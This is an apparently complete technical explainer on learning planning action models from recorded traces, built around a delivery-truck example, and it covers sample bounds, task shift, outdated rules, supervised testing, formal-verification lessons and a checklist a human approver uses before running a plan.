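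Suppose each trace uses a different truck, 30% of the trucks have a worn catch, and no fluent records wear. The traces then have the same statistics as if every truck had a good lock that failed at random 30% of the time, so a stochastic learner would estimate a 30% failure rate in either case. If the plan allows three attempts, the learned model predicts that all three will fail $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of the time. This is correct if the failures are random, but with worn catches the true figure is 30%, because a truck that fails once fails every time.

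The ranges that SAM+ calculates offer no protection, because they also depend on the model having the right form. Juba makes the general point that "the guarantees are only as good as the assumptions." If 100 recorded loadings involved only five trucks, they provide only five pieces of evidence about worn catches.

Repeated trials can separate some of these explanations. If someone loads each of ten trucks ten times, and every truck either always locks or never does, the cause is in the trucks. Mixed results for the same truck suggest chance or a hidden condition that changes between attempts, such as grit in the catch. If grit gets in independently each time, the stochastic model still correctly predicts the results of repeated attempts. But a mechanic who finds the grit can clean the catch before the truck leaves, which is better than planning for three attempts.

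## Checking whether the traces match deployment

Suppose the truck's traces come from ordinary parcel deliveries, and a furniture shop wants to hire it. Plans for the new jobs are still sound if the premises hold, because Juba and colleagues define a safe action model over every state. The change in tasks can only make the planner fail to find a plan more often.

A mismatch between the traces and deployment becomes dangerous when a premise of the soundness guarantee is also false, because the traces may come from conditions in which nobody could notice that it is false.

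### How many traces the training tasks require

Approximate completeness is the guarantee that depends on the tasks. Juba and colleagues prove that the lifted learner achieves it with $m$ traces if

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(2\ln 3\sum_{F,\,A}\;\prod_{t}\text{arity}(A,t)^{\text{arity}(F,t)} \;+\; \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $F$ runs over the fluents with blanks, $A$ over the lifted actions and $t$ over the object types. $\text{arity}(A,t)$ is the number of $A$'s parameters of type $t$. The sum counts the ways to fill a fluent's blanks with an action's parameters. For example, in "the truck is at this place", "this place" can be the start or the destination of Move, so this fluent and Move together add two to the sum.

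For the truck example, Juba and colleagues count two fluents, one for being at a place and one for being on the truck, which makes the sum 6. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the formula gives

$$\frac{2\ln 3\times 6+\ln 20}{0.05}\approx 323.6$$

so 324 traces are enough. Counting the truck's place and the package's place as separate fluents raises the sum to 8 and the number of traces to 412.

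The proof counts the possible models. A sum of 6 gives six possible facts for the preconditions and six for the effects. Each can appear as true, as false or not at all, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, models. Suppose a model would block the recorded solutions of more than 5% of the training tasks. The learner can end up with it only if none of those solutions appears in the traces, and the chance of that is at most $0.95^{324}$, about one in 16 million. Adding this up over all 531,441 models still gives less than a 5% chance that the learner ends up with any such model. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of trucks and places.

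For the grounded learner, Stern and Juba prove that this many traces are enough:

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2\ln d\;|A|}{\epsilon}\left(|X|+\log_2\frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

$|A|$ is the number of grounded actions, $|X|$ the number of variables that describe a state, and $d$ the largest number of values a variable can have. With ten actions and the same 5% targets, 20 two-valued variables require about 7,940 traces and 40 require about 13,490.

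A richer vocabulary therefore requires more traces. Each extra variable adds about 277 traces to the grounded bound. In the lifted truck model, the fluent "the package is heavy" adds about 88. If a team adds the fluent without collecting the extra traces, it loses the assurance that the planner can solve most tasks, but every plan the planner finds is still sound.

Both formulas give a number of traces that is enough for any distribution of tasks, and the benchmark experiments needed far fewer. The formulas also assume that each trace is drawn independently, so 324 traces of a driver repeating the same morning round don't meet the assumption.

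### When the mix of tasks changes

Some shifts in the tasks have a limited effect. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a solvable task $x$ in training and $Q(x)$ its probability in deployment, and let $U$ be the set of solvable tasks that the learned model can't solve. Suppose no task is more than $w$ times as frequent in deployment as in training, so that $Q(x)\le w\,P(x)$ for every $x$. Then

$$Q(U)=\sum_{x\in U}Q(x)\;\le\; w\sum_{x\in U}P(x)=w\,P(U)\;\le\; w\,\epsilon$$

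If the model leaves at most 5% of the training tasks unsolved and $w$ is 4, it leaves at most 20% unsolved in deployment. The planner will fail on the full 20% if all the unsolved tasks start with the truck at B and such tasks rise from 5% of the work to 20%. To keep the limit at 5% despite the shift, the team would have to train to an $\epsilon$ of 1.25%, which takes 1,295 traces in the truck example instead of 324.

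The failure bound does not cover tasks that never occur in training, because no multiple of their zero training probability can match their probability in deployment. If a tenth of the furniture shop's orders are of a completely new kind, the planner may fail on all of them. A 5% guarantee also gives no information when $w$ is 20 or more, because the bound is then at least 100%.

A shift also changes how much an approver can conclude when the planner finds no plan. Following Stern and Juba, let $\mu$ be the share of tasks that are solvable. The probability that a solution exists although the planner found none is

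$$\frac{\epsilon\,\mu}{1-(1-\epsilon)\,\mu}$$

if the model misses a share $\epsilon$ of the solvable tasks. With 90% of tasks solvable, this probability is 31% when the model misses 5% of them and 64% when it misses 20%. So after a large shift, "no plan found" is a poor reason for relaxing a constraint.

### Conditions that were constant in training

A hidden condition, such as the load on the old bridge or the weather, can stay the same through every trace and then vary in deployment. Suppose all the traces come from summer, the ramp at C freezes in January, and no fluent records ice. In summer, one fixed rule for Move described the truck's trips correctly, and a plan based on it would have worked. In January, a plan that relies on the same rule fails because the truck slides down the ramp.

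New tasks can introduce a hidden condition even when the season stays the same. The furniture shop may want its deliveries at five in the morning, when there is frost on the ramp in October. The trucks, the ramp and the physics are unchanged. The new task may even be identical to an old one when described in fluents, since no fluent records the time of day.

An approver can search the information that the traces include but the model ignores, such as dates, times, vehicle numbers and operators' names, for conditions that were constant during recording but will vary in deployment. If every trace came from one truck, for instance, someone should find out how the other trucks differ from it.

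Supervised trials of the planner's own plans can bound their failure rate in deployment. The inequality above applies to any fixed set of tasks, including those on which a plan fails. As with the sampled sensor readings, 300 independent trials without a failure put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and so below 4% in deployment if $w$ is 4. But a "task" now has to include the hidden circumstances. If the trials also took place in summer, icy mornings have probability zero in the trials and the inequality doesn't cover them. The original traces can't replace the trials, because they contain only successful runs of the operators' plans.

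### When the rules themselves change

Equipment wears out, and people replace it. Suppose the yard at C slopes, and a fluent records whether the truck's wheels are chocked. When the truck was new, its handbrake held it on the slope, and several traces show it unloading there without chocks, so the learner correctly dropped chocks from the preconditions of Unload. Two years later the brake has worn, and the truck rolls if it is unloaded at C without chocks.

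No trace contains an error, and each was evidence for a rule that was true when the trace was recorded. But the old and new traces together produce an unsound model. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that one fixed model generated all the traces.

| Traces used | Learned requirement for chocks | Sound for the worn truck? |
|---|---|---|
| Old traces only | None | No |
| Old and new traces together | None | No |
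| New traces only | Chocks in place | Yes |

Adding new traces doesn't correct for the old ones, because the learner never restores a precondition it has removed or drops an effect it has listed. For example, if the old tail lift closed by itself after unloading and its replacement stays open, a learner given both sets of traces will still list "the tail lift is closed" as an effect of unloading.

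So the old steps have to be discarded, but only for the actions affected, because the learner learns each action's rule only from that action's own steps. If the brake matters for Load and Unload but not for Move, the old Move steps can stay. Someone has to judge which actions are affected, and it is easy to overlook one. As with doubtful readings, it is safer to discard a step when in doubt.

If a tail lift was replaced, the maintenance records give the installation date, so the team knows where to cut the traces. A brake that weakened over two years offers no such clear cutoff. The team can either use only recent traces or restore the brake to the condition it was in when the traces were recorded.

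### Detecting and repairing an outdated model

Relearning from scratch discards the parts of the old model that are still correct. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (2022) describes a program that starts from an agent's previous model and uses observations and queries to find out what has changed. The paper tests the program using six planning-competition domains as the changed agents and randomly altered versions of those domains as the outdated models.

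*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that has to notice the change by itself. It stores a language-model agent's knowledge of its environment as rules that later observations can refute. A new rule may guide the agent's plans only after it has held in separate episodes and independent tests, and a rule meant to apply generally must also hold with different objects. When counterexamples appear, the system narrows the rule to the cases that the evidence still supports, suspends it, or retires it.

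In one test, an agent had to fetch a box from behind a locked door. Only one of three keys worked, and the working key changed without notice after 20 of the 40 episodes. The comparison agent used the same language model but couldn't use learned rules. Each figure covers 60 episodes.

| Version of the task | EvoBelief, before the change | EvoBelief, after | No learned rules, before | No learned rules, after |
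|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and both hands empty | 62% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Unlocked door opens only on a second, empty-handed try | 78% | 82% | 2% | 0% |
| Control version, less adversarial | 83% | 78% | 48% | 50% |

The jump to 95% doesn't mean the change helped, because the agent spent many of the early episodes on experiments, which lowered its first score. The first two rows also come from the versions the researchers used to develop the system. On three new versions, the agent solved 69.6% of episodes overall, compared with 1.3% without learned rules.

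This is good evidence that an agent can recover from a change in the rules if its mistakes do little harm. The agent discovers that the key has changed when the old key fails, which in a simulated grid wastes only one move. With the worn handbrake, it would discover the problem only when a truck rolled across the yard. When the researchers removed the agent's experiments, its success fell to the level it reached without learned rules, so the experiments are essential to the method. Wang and colleagues suggest explicit risk limits or human approval where experiments are costly or irreversible.

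After detecting the change, an engineer still has to work out how to correct the rule. Suppose the truck rolled while it was unloading without chocks, on the slope, with its headlights off. The failure shows that the old rule for Unload is wrong, but a missing requirement for chocks, level ground or headlights would explain the failure equally well. If the engineer adds "the headlights are on", the new rule fits all the observations, but the truck will roll again when it unloads on the slope without chocks and with its headlights on.

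Hwang and Won (2026) study this ambiguity in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*. They simulated 24 devices with two stages each. Each stage has a hidden rule that determines which combinations of four switches it accepts. The controller starts with a wrong rule for each stage and six observations. On one device, 20 corrections to the first rule and nine to the second still fitted everything observed.

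A language model proposed one correction for each stage. The researchers compared a controller that treated the proposal as certain with one that gave it half the weight and spread the other half evenly over all the corrections that fitted. The second controller's total cost was 2.14% lower, mostly because of savings on a few of the devices. When the controllers also learned from their ordinary work, weighting all the corrections equally led to a lower cost than giving the language model's proposal half the weight.

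The saving is small partly because failure does little harm in this simulation. A backup that always works completes any task at a cost of 8, so a bad choice never raises the total much above that. Someone approving an irreversible action has no such backup, and should approve it only where it is allowed under every remaining explanation. After the accident at C, that means unloading on level ground, with chocks and with the headlights on, until new traces show which of these conditions are unnecessary.

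Passing a set of tests isn't enough to show that a repair is right. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) compared language models, almost all of them publicly downloadable, with a conventional program at repairing 12 planning models from an existing benchmark. The planning models contained deliberate random errors, and each came with plans that should work and plans that should fail at a certain action. The conventional program searched for the smallest set of changes that made every plan work or fail as it should. Each language model tried the repairs once from the faulty rules alone and once with the test plans as well.

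| Method | Proposed changes that were right | True corrections found | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set of changes | 69% | 41% | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, from the rules alone | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the rules and test plans | 85% | 83% | 92% |

The conventional program passed every test but found fewer than half of the true corrections. When several equally small sets of changes pass, it picks one arbitrarily. The language models found many more true corrections because they could use the names of the actions and fluents as clues, but their corrections didn't always pass the tests. In one domain, GLM 5.2's pass rate fell to 6%.

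The language models' advantage may not carry over to a worn truck. The benchmark used damaged versions of a standard model, so the right repair was usually the rule that the names suggest. In the handbrake case, the standard rule itself is out of date, and the word "Unload" doesn't indicate that this truck now needs chocks.

Tests of this kind also cover only a finite number of plans. In *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, Sheng and Bercher point out that finite lists of good and bad plans can't capture a property of infinitely many plans, such as "no plan ever unloads on the slope at C without chocks". They propose writing these requirements in temporal logic, so that the repaired model has to satisfy them as well.

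### Plans that no demonstrator would have made

Even if the tasks and the rules stay the same, the planner can take the truck into conditions that nobody tested. Stern and Juba show, in their proof of approximate completeness, that the learned model usually permits the solution a demonstrator would have used, but the planner may return a different one.

Suppose the truck loads and unloads with an electric hoist that overheats if it runs twice without a pause. No fluent represents the hoist's temperature. In every trace, the truck drives somewhere between uses of the hoist, so the motor always has time to cool. In one trace, the truck arrives empty at C, where package 1 is already standing, and loads package 2.

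The planner now has to bring package 1 to C and take package 2 away. It returns a plan that unloads package 1 and immediately loads package 2, but when the plan is executed, the hoist cuts out with package 2 in the air.

Just before the second lift, the truck and both packages are at C and nothing is on the truck. The trace records the same values before its successful lift, so even a grounded learner, which would detect an unfamiliar combination of fluents, has no basis for rejecting this one. The two cases differ in what the truck did beforehand, which the model represents only through the fluents.

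Planners that look for short plans make this more likely. If an operator drove once around the yard to let the hoist cool, the model represents this as two moves that achieve nothing, and the planner will leave them out.

A simple program can find some of these cases by listing every pair of consecutive actions in the plan that never occurs in the traces. It would flag loading straight after unloading, and someone who knows the hoist could then object. The planner could also penalize unrecorded pairs, so that it uses them only when the alternatives are much longer. The penalty doesn't affect soundness. Neither method would catch a motor that overheats after an hour of heavy use, because each pair of actions in that hour might appear in the traces.

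When the premises hold, new combinations of actions are not a problem, because the theorem covers all of them. They are the reason for learning a model instead of replaying old runs. The list of unfamiliar pairs is useful because nobody can be certain that the premises hold, and a hidden condition is most likely to show up where the plan departs from what people have done before.

### What the demonstrators avoided

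Juba imagines the traces as demonstrations by a human operator, who may avoid a place for reasons that the fluents don't capture, as with the road over the water main. Suppose there are four locations, A, B, C and D, and in all the traces the operators drove between A, B and D but never went to C.

In the grounded model, the truck can't go to C, because none of the six possible moves to or from C appears in the traces. The lifted model permits all six after one recorded trip between any two other places.

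The traces would look the same for any of these reasons:

- The ground at C is too soft for a truck. Move will fail there, and the theorem doesn't apply.
- C is next to a hospice, and the operators don't want to disturb the patients. The truck will arrive as predicted, and the plan is sound but harmful.
- Nobody ever ordered anything from C. The trip may be perfectly harmless.

The order book can help distinguish the last reason from the other two. If a quarter of all orders were for C, the chance of finding none for C among 50 randomly chosen orders would be less than one in a million, so the operators must have been turning those orders down. If only 1% of orders were for C, even 200 randomly chosen orders would include none for C 13% of the time by chance.

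The traces alone can't show whether they match deployment, because they contain only completed jobs. Stern and Juba consider demonstrators who leave some solvable tasks unsolved, but they have in mind a lack of time or memory, and they compare the learned planner only with what the demonstrator could do. A job that an operator refused on principle is missing from the traces just like a job on which a program ran out of memory, and a planner with a lifted model may solve both.

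Operators can also hold back in less obvious ways. Whether the learned model preserves their caution depends on the fluents and on the kind of learner:

| What the operators did | Grounded model | Lifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Never drove to C | Forbids the trip | Allows it |
| Drove to C only with an empty truck | Forbids the trip with a load | Allows it |
| Drove to C only at night, which no fluent records | Allows it at any hour | Allows it at any hour |
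| Never used the crane at all | Has no rule for the crane | Has no rule for the crane |

The grounded model's protection is accidental. One trip to C by a new driver who hasn't heard about the hospice is enough to add the action to the model.

A team can preserve the operators' restraint in a lifted model without knowing the reason for it. They add a fluent, "the operators use this place", which is true of A, B and D and false of C. Every recorded trip went to a place where the fluent was true, so the learner keeps it as a precondition of Move, and the planner can't send the truck to C. A location that opens next year is also off limits until somebody decides otherwise. This will block some harmless trips, and asking the operators why they avoid C is still better, particularly while they still work there.

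Restraint within a single action is harder to preserve. A human driver slows down near a school and waits when a child is standing at the kerb, but the log records all of this as Move. When a machine carries out the plan, its Move may be much less careful. Adding a fluent for every such precaution isn't practical. The team can instead record new traces using the controller that will carry out the plans, supervised by a person who can stop it, and leave the human drivers' traces out of the model.

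## Deciding whether to run the plan, with a worked example

Six packages are at a depot, one for each of six shops. The truck has three slots, each holding one package, and must finish at the depot. The shortest plan has two rounds. In each round, the truck loads three packages, unloads one at each of three shops and returns. A round takes three Loads, three Unloads and four Moves, so the plan has 20 actions.

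The plan relies on ten starting literals: the truck is at the depot, the six packages are there too, and the three slots are free. Other literals, such as the truck not being at a shop, follow from these. The team learned a lifted model from 400 six-delivery runs by human drivers. An approver now has to decide whether the truck may carry out the plan without a driver.

### Testing the traces for contradictions

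One of the three rules of Juba and colleagues is that a literal absent after an action is not one of its effects. SAM learning does not use this rule, but it can be used to test the premises. If the premises hold, every learned effect is a real effect, so it must be present after every recorded use of the action. Once the model is finished, a program can search the traces again for a use after which a learned effect is absent. A single case proves that a premise is false.

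Suppose the program finds that after three of the 2,400 recorded Loads, the package was not in the slot. There are several possible explanations:

- A recorded value is wrong.
- Load works only some of the time, by chance or because of some circumstance.
- Somebody took the package out again before the next recorded state.
- The log uses "Load" for two different procedures.
- The equipment changed between the earlier and later traces.
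- Someone entered the same object for two parameters.

The contradiction doesn't show which of these is true, so someone has to investigate. Here, the video shows all three packages in their slots. The slot sensor failed to detect them, and the log kept listing them at the depot, their last known location. Each recorded state was therefore possible but wrong.

This matters more for Unload than for Load. Unload needs the package to be in the slot, and the same sensor supplies that value. If the sensor is wrong equally often before Unload, and its errors are independent, the chance that the learner kept this precondition through 2,400 Unloads is

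$$\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2400}\right)^{2400} \approx 5\%$$

The test can't detect the missing precondition, because it examines only effects. But the contradiction in Load gives the team a reason to check every Unload that led the learner to delete a precondition. They remove the misread steps and relearn the model, and the planner then returns the 20-action plan.

Passing the test proves little. An action with only one recorded use passes automatically. The pump rule that wrongly allowed the pump to run without power would pass because its effects were right and only its preconditions were wrong. The siren that never changed in the traces would pass because the learner listed no effect for it. The test would also miss random breakages if none occurred in 50 recorded uses of Unload, which is likely at a breakage rate of 1%.

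### Running the planner's own plans under supervision

Supervised runs provide stronger evidence. The team draws tasks at random from the expected work, and the planner makes a plan for each. Someone checks the starting state by hand, and a supervisor stays ready to stop the truck. After every action, the team compares each fluent's true value with its predicted value. If any differ, the whole run fails.

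If a run fails with probability $p$, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

So if all 300 runs match, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1% per run. By the earlier inequality for task shifts, this limit rises to 4% in deployment if the rules are unchanged and no kind of task is more than four times as frequent as in testing.

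| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit per run | After a fourfold shift |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 38% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 12% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 1.0% |

The test runs have to resemble the planned run. If the team tested only single deliveries, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, a plan with six deliveries fails 5.9% of the time. The team must also fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep going until they get 300 clean runs in a row, the calculation no longer holds. One mismatch in a planned series of 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the team changes the model because of the mismatch, the count restarts from zero, since the earlier runs tested a different model.

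The limit also applies to the average failure rate across tasks. An average of 1% could mean that every plan has a 1% chance of failing, or that one task in 100 always fails. Before applying the figure to the 20-action plan, the approver should check whether the plan contains anything rare or absent in the tests, such as a drive with all three slots full.

### Adding the risk of a wrong starting state

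The supervised runs started from verified states, so the 4% does not include the risk that the planner receives a wrong one. Suppose each of the ten starting literals is read with 99.5% accuracy and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one is wrong is 4.9%, which brings the total to

$$4\times 1\% + \left(1-0.995^{10}\right) \approx 4\% + 4.9\% \approx 9\%$$

Adding the two figures is cautious, because some misreadings do no harm and the failure rate may be well below its upper limit. However, the sum is only as reliable as its inputs, and the factor of four is a judgement about future work. Showing with 95% confidence that the readings are at least 99.5% accurate takes about 600 checked values without an error. The limit on the failure rate also has 95% confidence, so the chance that both limits hold is at least 90%.

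The easiest way to lower the limit is to have someone check the ten facts before the truck leaves. If these checks are reliable, the limit falls from 9% to about 4%. Testing alone can't lower it that far, because even a million clean runs would leave the 4.9%.

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens if the plan fails. It may be acceptable if the truck is carrying six parcels of shirts and a failed action only makes it stop. If the parcels contain medicine that patients need the same evening, the approver might insist on the hand check and more supervised runs, or send a driver.

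### Harm that gets no number

The 9% covers only failures that change a recorded fluent. The truck could have leaked oil in all 300 supervised runs, and the team would still have counted 300 successes because it delivered every package as predicted. The team therefore cannot use these runs to put an upper limit on unrecorded harm.

Supervisors can provide some evidence about damage by writing down any they see. But a supervisor beside the truck can't see a cracked pipe under the road, and a cellar may not flood until the next day.

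People who know the site should therefore go through the plan before the run, with the stops marked on a map. They could include a regular driver, the maintenance staff and someone from each shop. The driver might know that a truck parked at the fourth shop blocks the fire exit of the flats upstairs. No fluent records the exit, so the team could not have learned this from the model or the runs. The team can move the stop or add a fluent and a constraint.

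This review produces a list of objections, not a percentage. If nobody objects, the approver knows only that these reviewers thought of no serious harm from this plan. Adding a guess such as 1% to the 9% would make it look as if the trials supported the whole total.

### Plan robustness

*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) proposes a measure for when a team can say exactly which parts of a model are doubtful. The modeler marks preconditions and effects that an action might have and gives each a probability, which defaults to one half. Each way of settling all the doubts produces a complete model, called a *completion*, so $K$ doubts give $2^K$ completions.

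The *robustness* of a plan $\pi$ is the total probability of the completions $D_i$ in which it reaches the goal:

$$R(\pi)=\sum_{D_i:\ \pi \text{ reaches the goal in } D_i} \Pr(D_i)$$

If all completions are equally likely, this is simply the share of them in which the plan works.

This example has the same structure as an abstract one in the paper. A truck follows a two-action plan to tell a shop's staff that a package has arrived. It rings the shop's bell and then unloads. The mains power is off, and the team is unsure about three things: whether the bell needs mains power, whether unloading also alerts the staff through a sensor in the bay, and whether unloading trips the mains switch. The third makes no difference because the power is already off, so each row of the table stands for two completions.

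| Does the bell need power? | Does unloading alert the staff? | Staff alerted if the truck skips a blocked action | Staff alerted if a blocked action ends the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

If the truck skips a blocked action, the plan works in six of the eight completions, so its robustness is 75%. If a blocked action ends the plan, the plan works in only four, so its robustness is 50%. If the team is 90% sure that the bell needs power, these figures fall to 55% and 10%. Nguyen and colleagues mainly use the first convention because it lets a planner improve a plan by adding backup actions. Soundness requires every action to execute, so the second convention is the relevant one for a SAM plan.

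A plan from a SAM model has a robustness of 100% if the only completions are the models that fit the traces, because the learner permits only what all of those models agree on. Robustness becomes informative when the team doubts the traces. Suppose the learner dropped "the tail lift is level" from the preconditions of Load because of a single reading, and the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the reading was wrong and Load needs a level lift. If the lift is tilted today and the team has no other doubts, the plan's robustness is 90%.

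The six Loads don't reduce this to $0.9^6$, or 53%, because Load either has the precondition every time or never has it. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about a robot whose gripper may be unable to lift heavy balls, in which case trying again doesn't help.

Somebody has to list every doubtful precondition and effect in the model's vocabulary, and the calculation assumes that the real model is one of the completions. If nobody lists the possibility that a bridge is too weak, a plan can have a robustness of 100% and still fail because the bridge collapses. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (2017) presents a planner that uses traces of past successful plans to reduce the work of modeling. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) deals with missing fluents by planning for a weighted set of candidate models that contain new fluents, but the resulting probability still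 covers only the candidates in the set.

The approver shouldn't add the missing 10% to the 9% from the trials. The 10% is the team's opinion about one rule, while the 9% comes partly from counting failures, which would include any that this rule caused. Robustness is more useful for choosing between plans or deciding which doubt to investigate first. Here, levelling the tail lift before the truck leaves would remove the doubt, as long as the lift stays level.

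### Experience with formally verified software

Formally verified software has a longer record of what goes wrong when a proof rests on assumptions. Developers write a specification of what a program should do, and a proof checker confirms that the code meets it. The proof assumes that other components, such as the operating system and the proof checker itself, work correctly. These components and the specification make up the *trusted computing base*.

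In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Bugs | Example | Counterpart for the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed a reliable network but used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages | Sensors, logs and controller |
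| Specification | 2 | A test checked a condition that was always true | Goal and constraints |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the proof-checking program had crashed | Programs for learning, planning and checking |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None found | The reasoning from the premises to a sound plan |

One of the 11 bugs occurred in code generated from a verified function. The code ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use. The bug resembles a hidden condition in an action model.

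The researchers searched the verified systems for protocol errors for more than eight months and found none, while a year of bug reports from four unverified systems included 12. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the verified systems were small research prototypes and the unverified ones were large products. They also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere.

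Other evidence mostly agrees. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of the problems found in this C compiler were in its verified parts. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes over 105 million automated tests of a verified compression program. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find one in the underlying system that ran it and a crash in an unverified part.

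Proofs and specifications can contain errors too. In February, Bhargavan, who helped develop the cryptographic library libcrux, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint last revised in June, reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code and four in verified specification and proof code, including a false proof.

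These counts aren't failure rates, and software differs from a truck on a public road, but the counts do suggest that an approver should spend more time checking the premises than rechecking the theorem. They also point to another assumption, that the programs implement the algorithms correctly. The theorem doesn't help if, for example, a script approves every plan whenever the checker crashes.

Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving verification tools faulty input. Their testing toolkit, which includes such tests, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. For the truck, the team could delete the first Load from the plan and confirm that the checker rejects the result. To test the constraints, they could submit a plan that does something they want to forbid. Fonseca and colleagues found a gap in one specification in a similar way, when they disabled a server's protection against executing the same request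 twice and the altered program still passed verification.

An approver should also find out what each check relies on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the proof checker Lean accepting an absurdly short proof. Lean's compiled code gave a different answer from its logical definition, and the two together produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The core of the proof checker was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that the proof relied on the compiled code. A learned action model should come with a similar list, including the traces the learner used, the steps the team removed and the preconditions someone deleted by hand.

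### What to check before approving the plan

Any entry in the last column of the table is enough reason to withhold the plan until someone resolves it, even if the other results are good. The decision depends on every row, though only the first seven are premises of the theorem.

| Premise or condition | Available test | What passing shows | Reason to withhold the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed model, in the given vocabulary and rule form, describes the traces and the planned run | Supervised runs in deployment conditions | Recorded failures are rare on similar tasks in similar conditions | The equipment has changed, or a condition that never varied in testing will vary now |
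| The recorded values are true | Hand-checked sample, and a review of deletions that rest on few readings | The error rate is probably below a known limit | An irreversible action lost a precondition because of a reading nobody can confirm |
| The log names every action correctly | Comparison of sampled steps with video | The sampled names are right | One name covers procedures with different requirements |
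| Each action always has the same effects | Contradiction test and repeated trials | Any variation was too rare to appear, or its cause didn't vary | A learned effect is missing after some use, and nobody knows why |
| Nothing except the agent's actions changes a fluent | Video of the recorded changes, and a check of who can enter the site | No outside change appeared in the steps checked | People or other machines can change something the plan relies on |
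| In a lifted model, different parameters stand for different objects | Search of the traces and the plan for repeated objects | The premise holds, if the log identifies objects correctly | An action names the same object twice |
| The planner has the true starting state | Hand check of the literals the plan relies on | Those literals were true at the time of the check | Nobody can confirm one of them, or it may change before the truck leaves |
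| The programs carry out the algorithms correctly | Deliberately faulty traces and plans | The programs reject those particular faults | The checker accepts a plan that cannot work |
| The goal and constraints exclude harm that the fluents record | Reading every predicted change, and submitting forbidden plans | The readers found no harmful change, and the checker rejected the forbidden plans | A predicted state is harmful |
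| The plan causes no serious harm that the fluents omit | Review by people who know the site | The reviewers thought of no such harm | A reviewer names a serious harm that nobody has ruled out |
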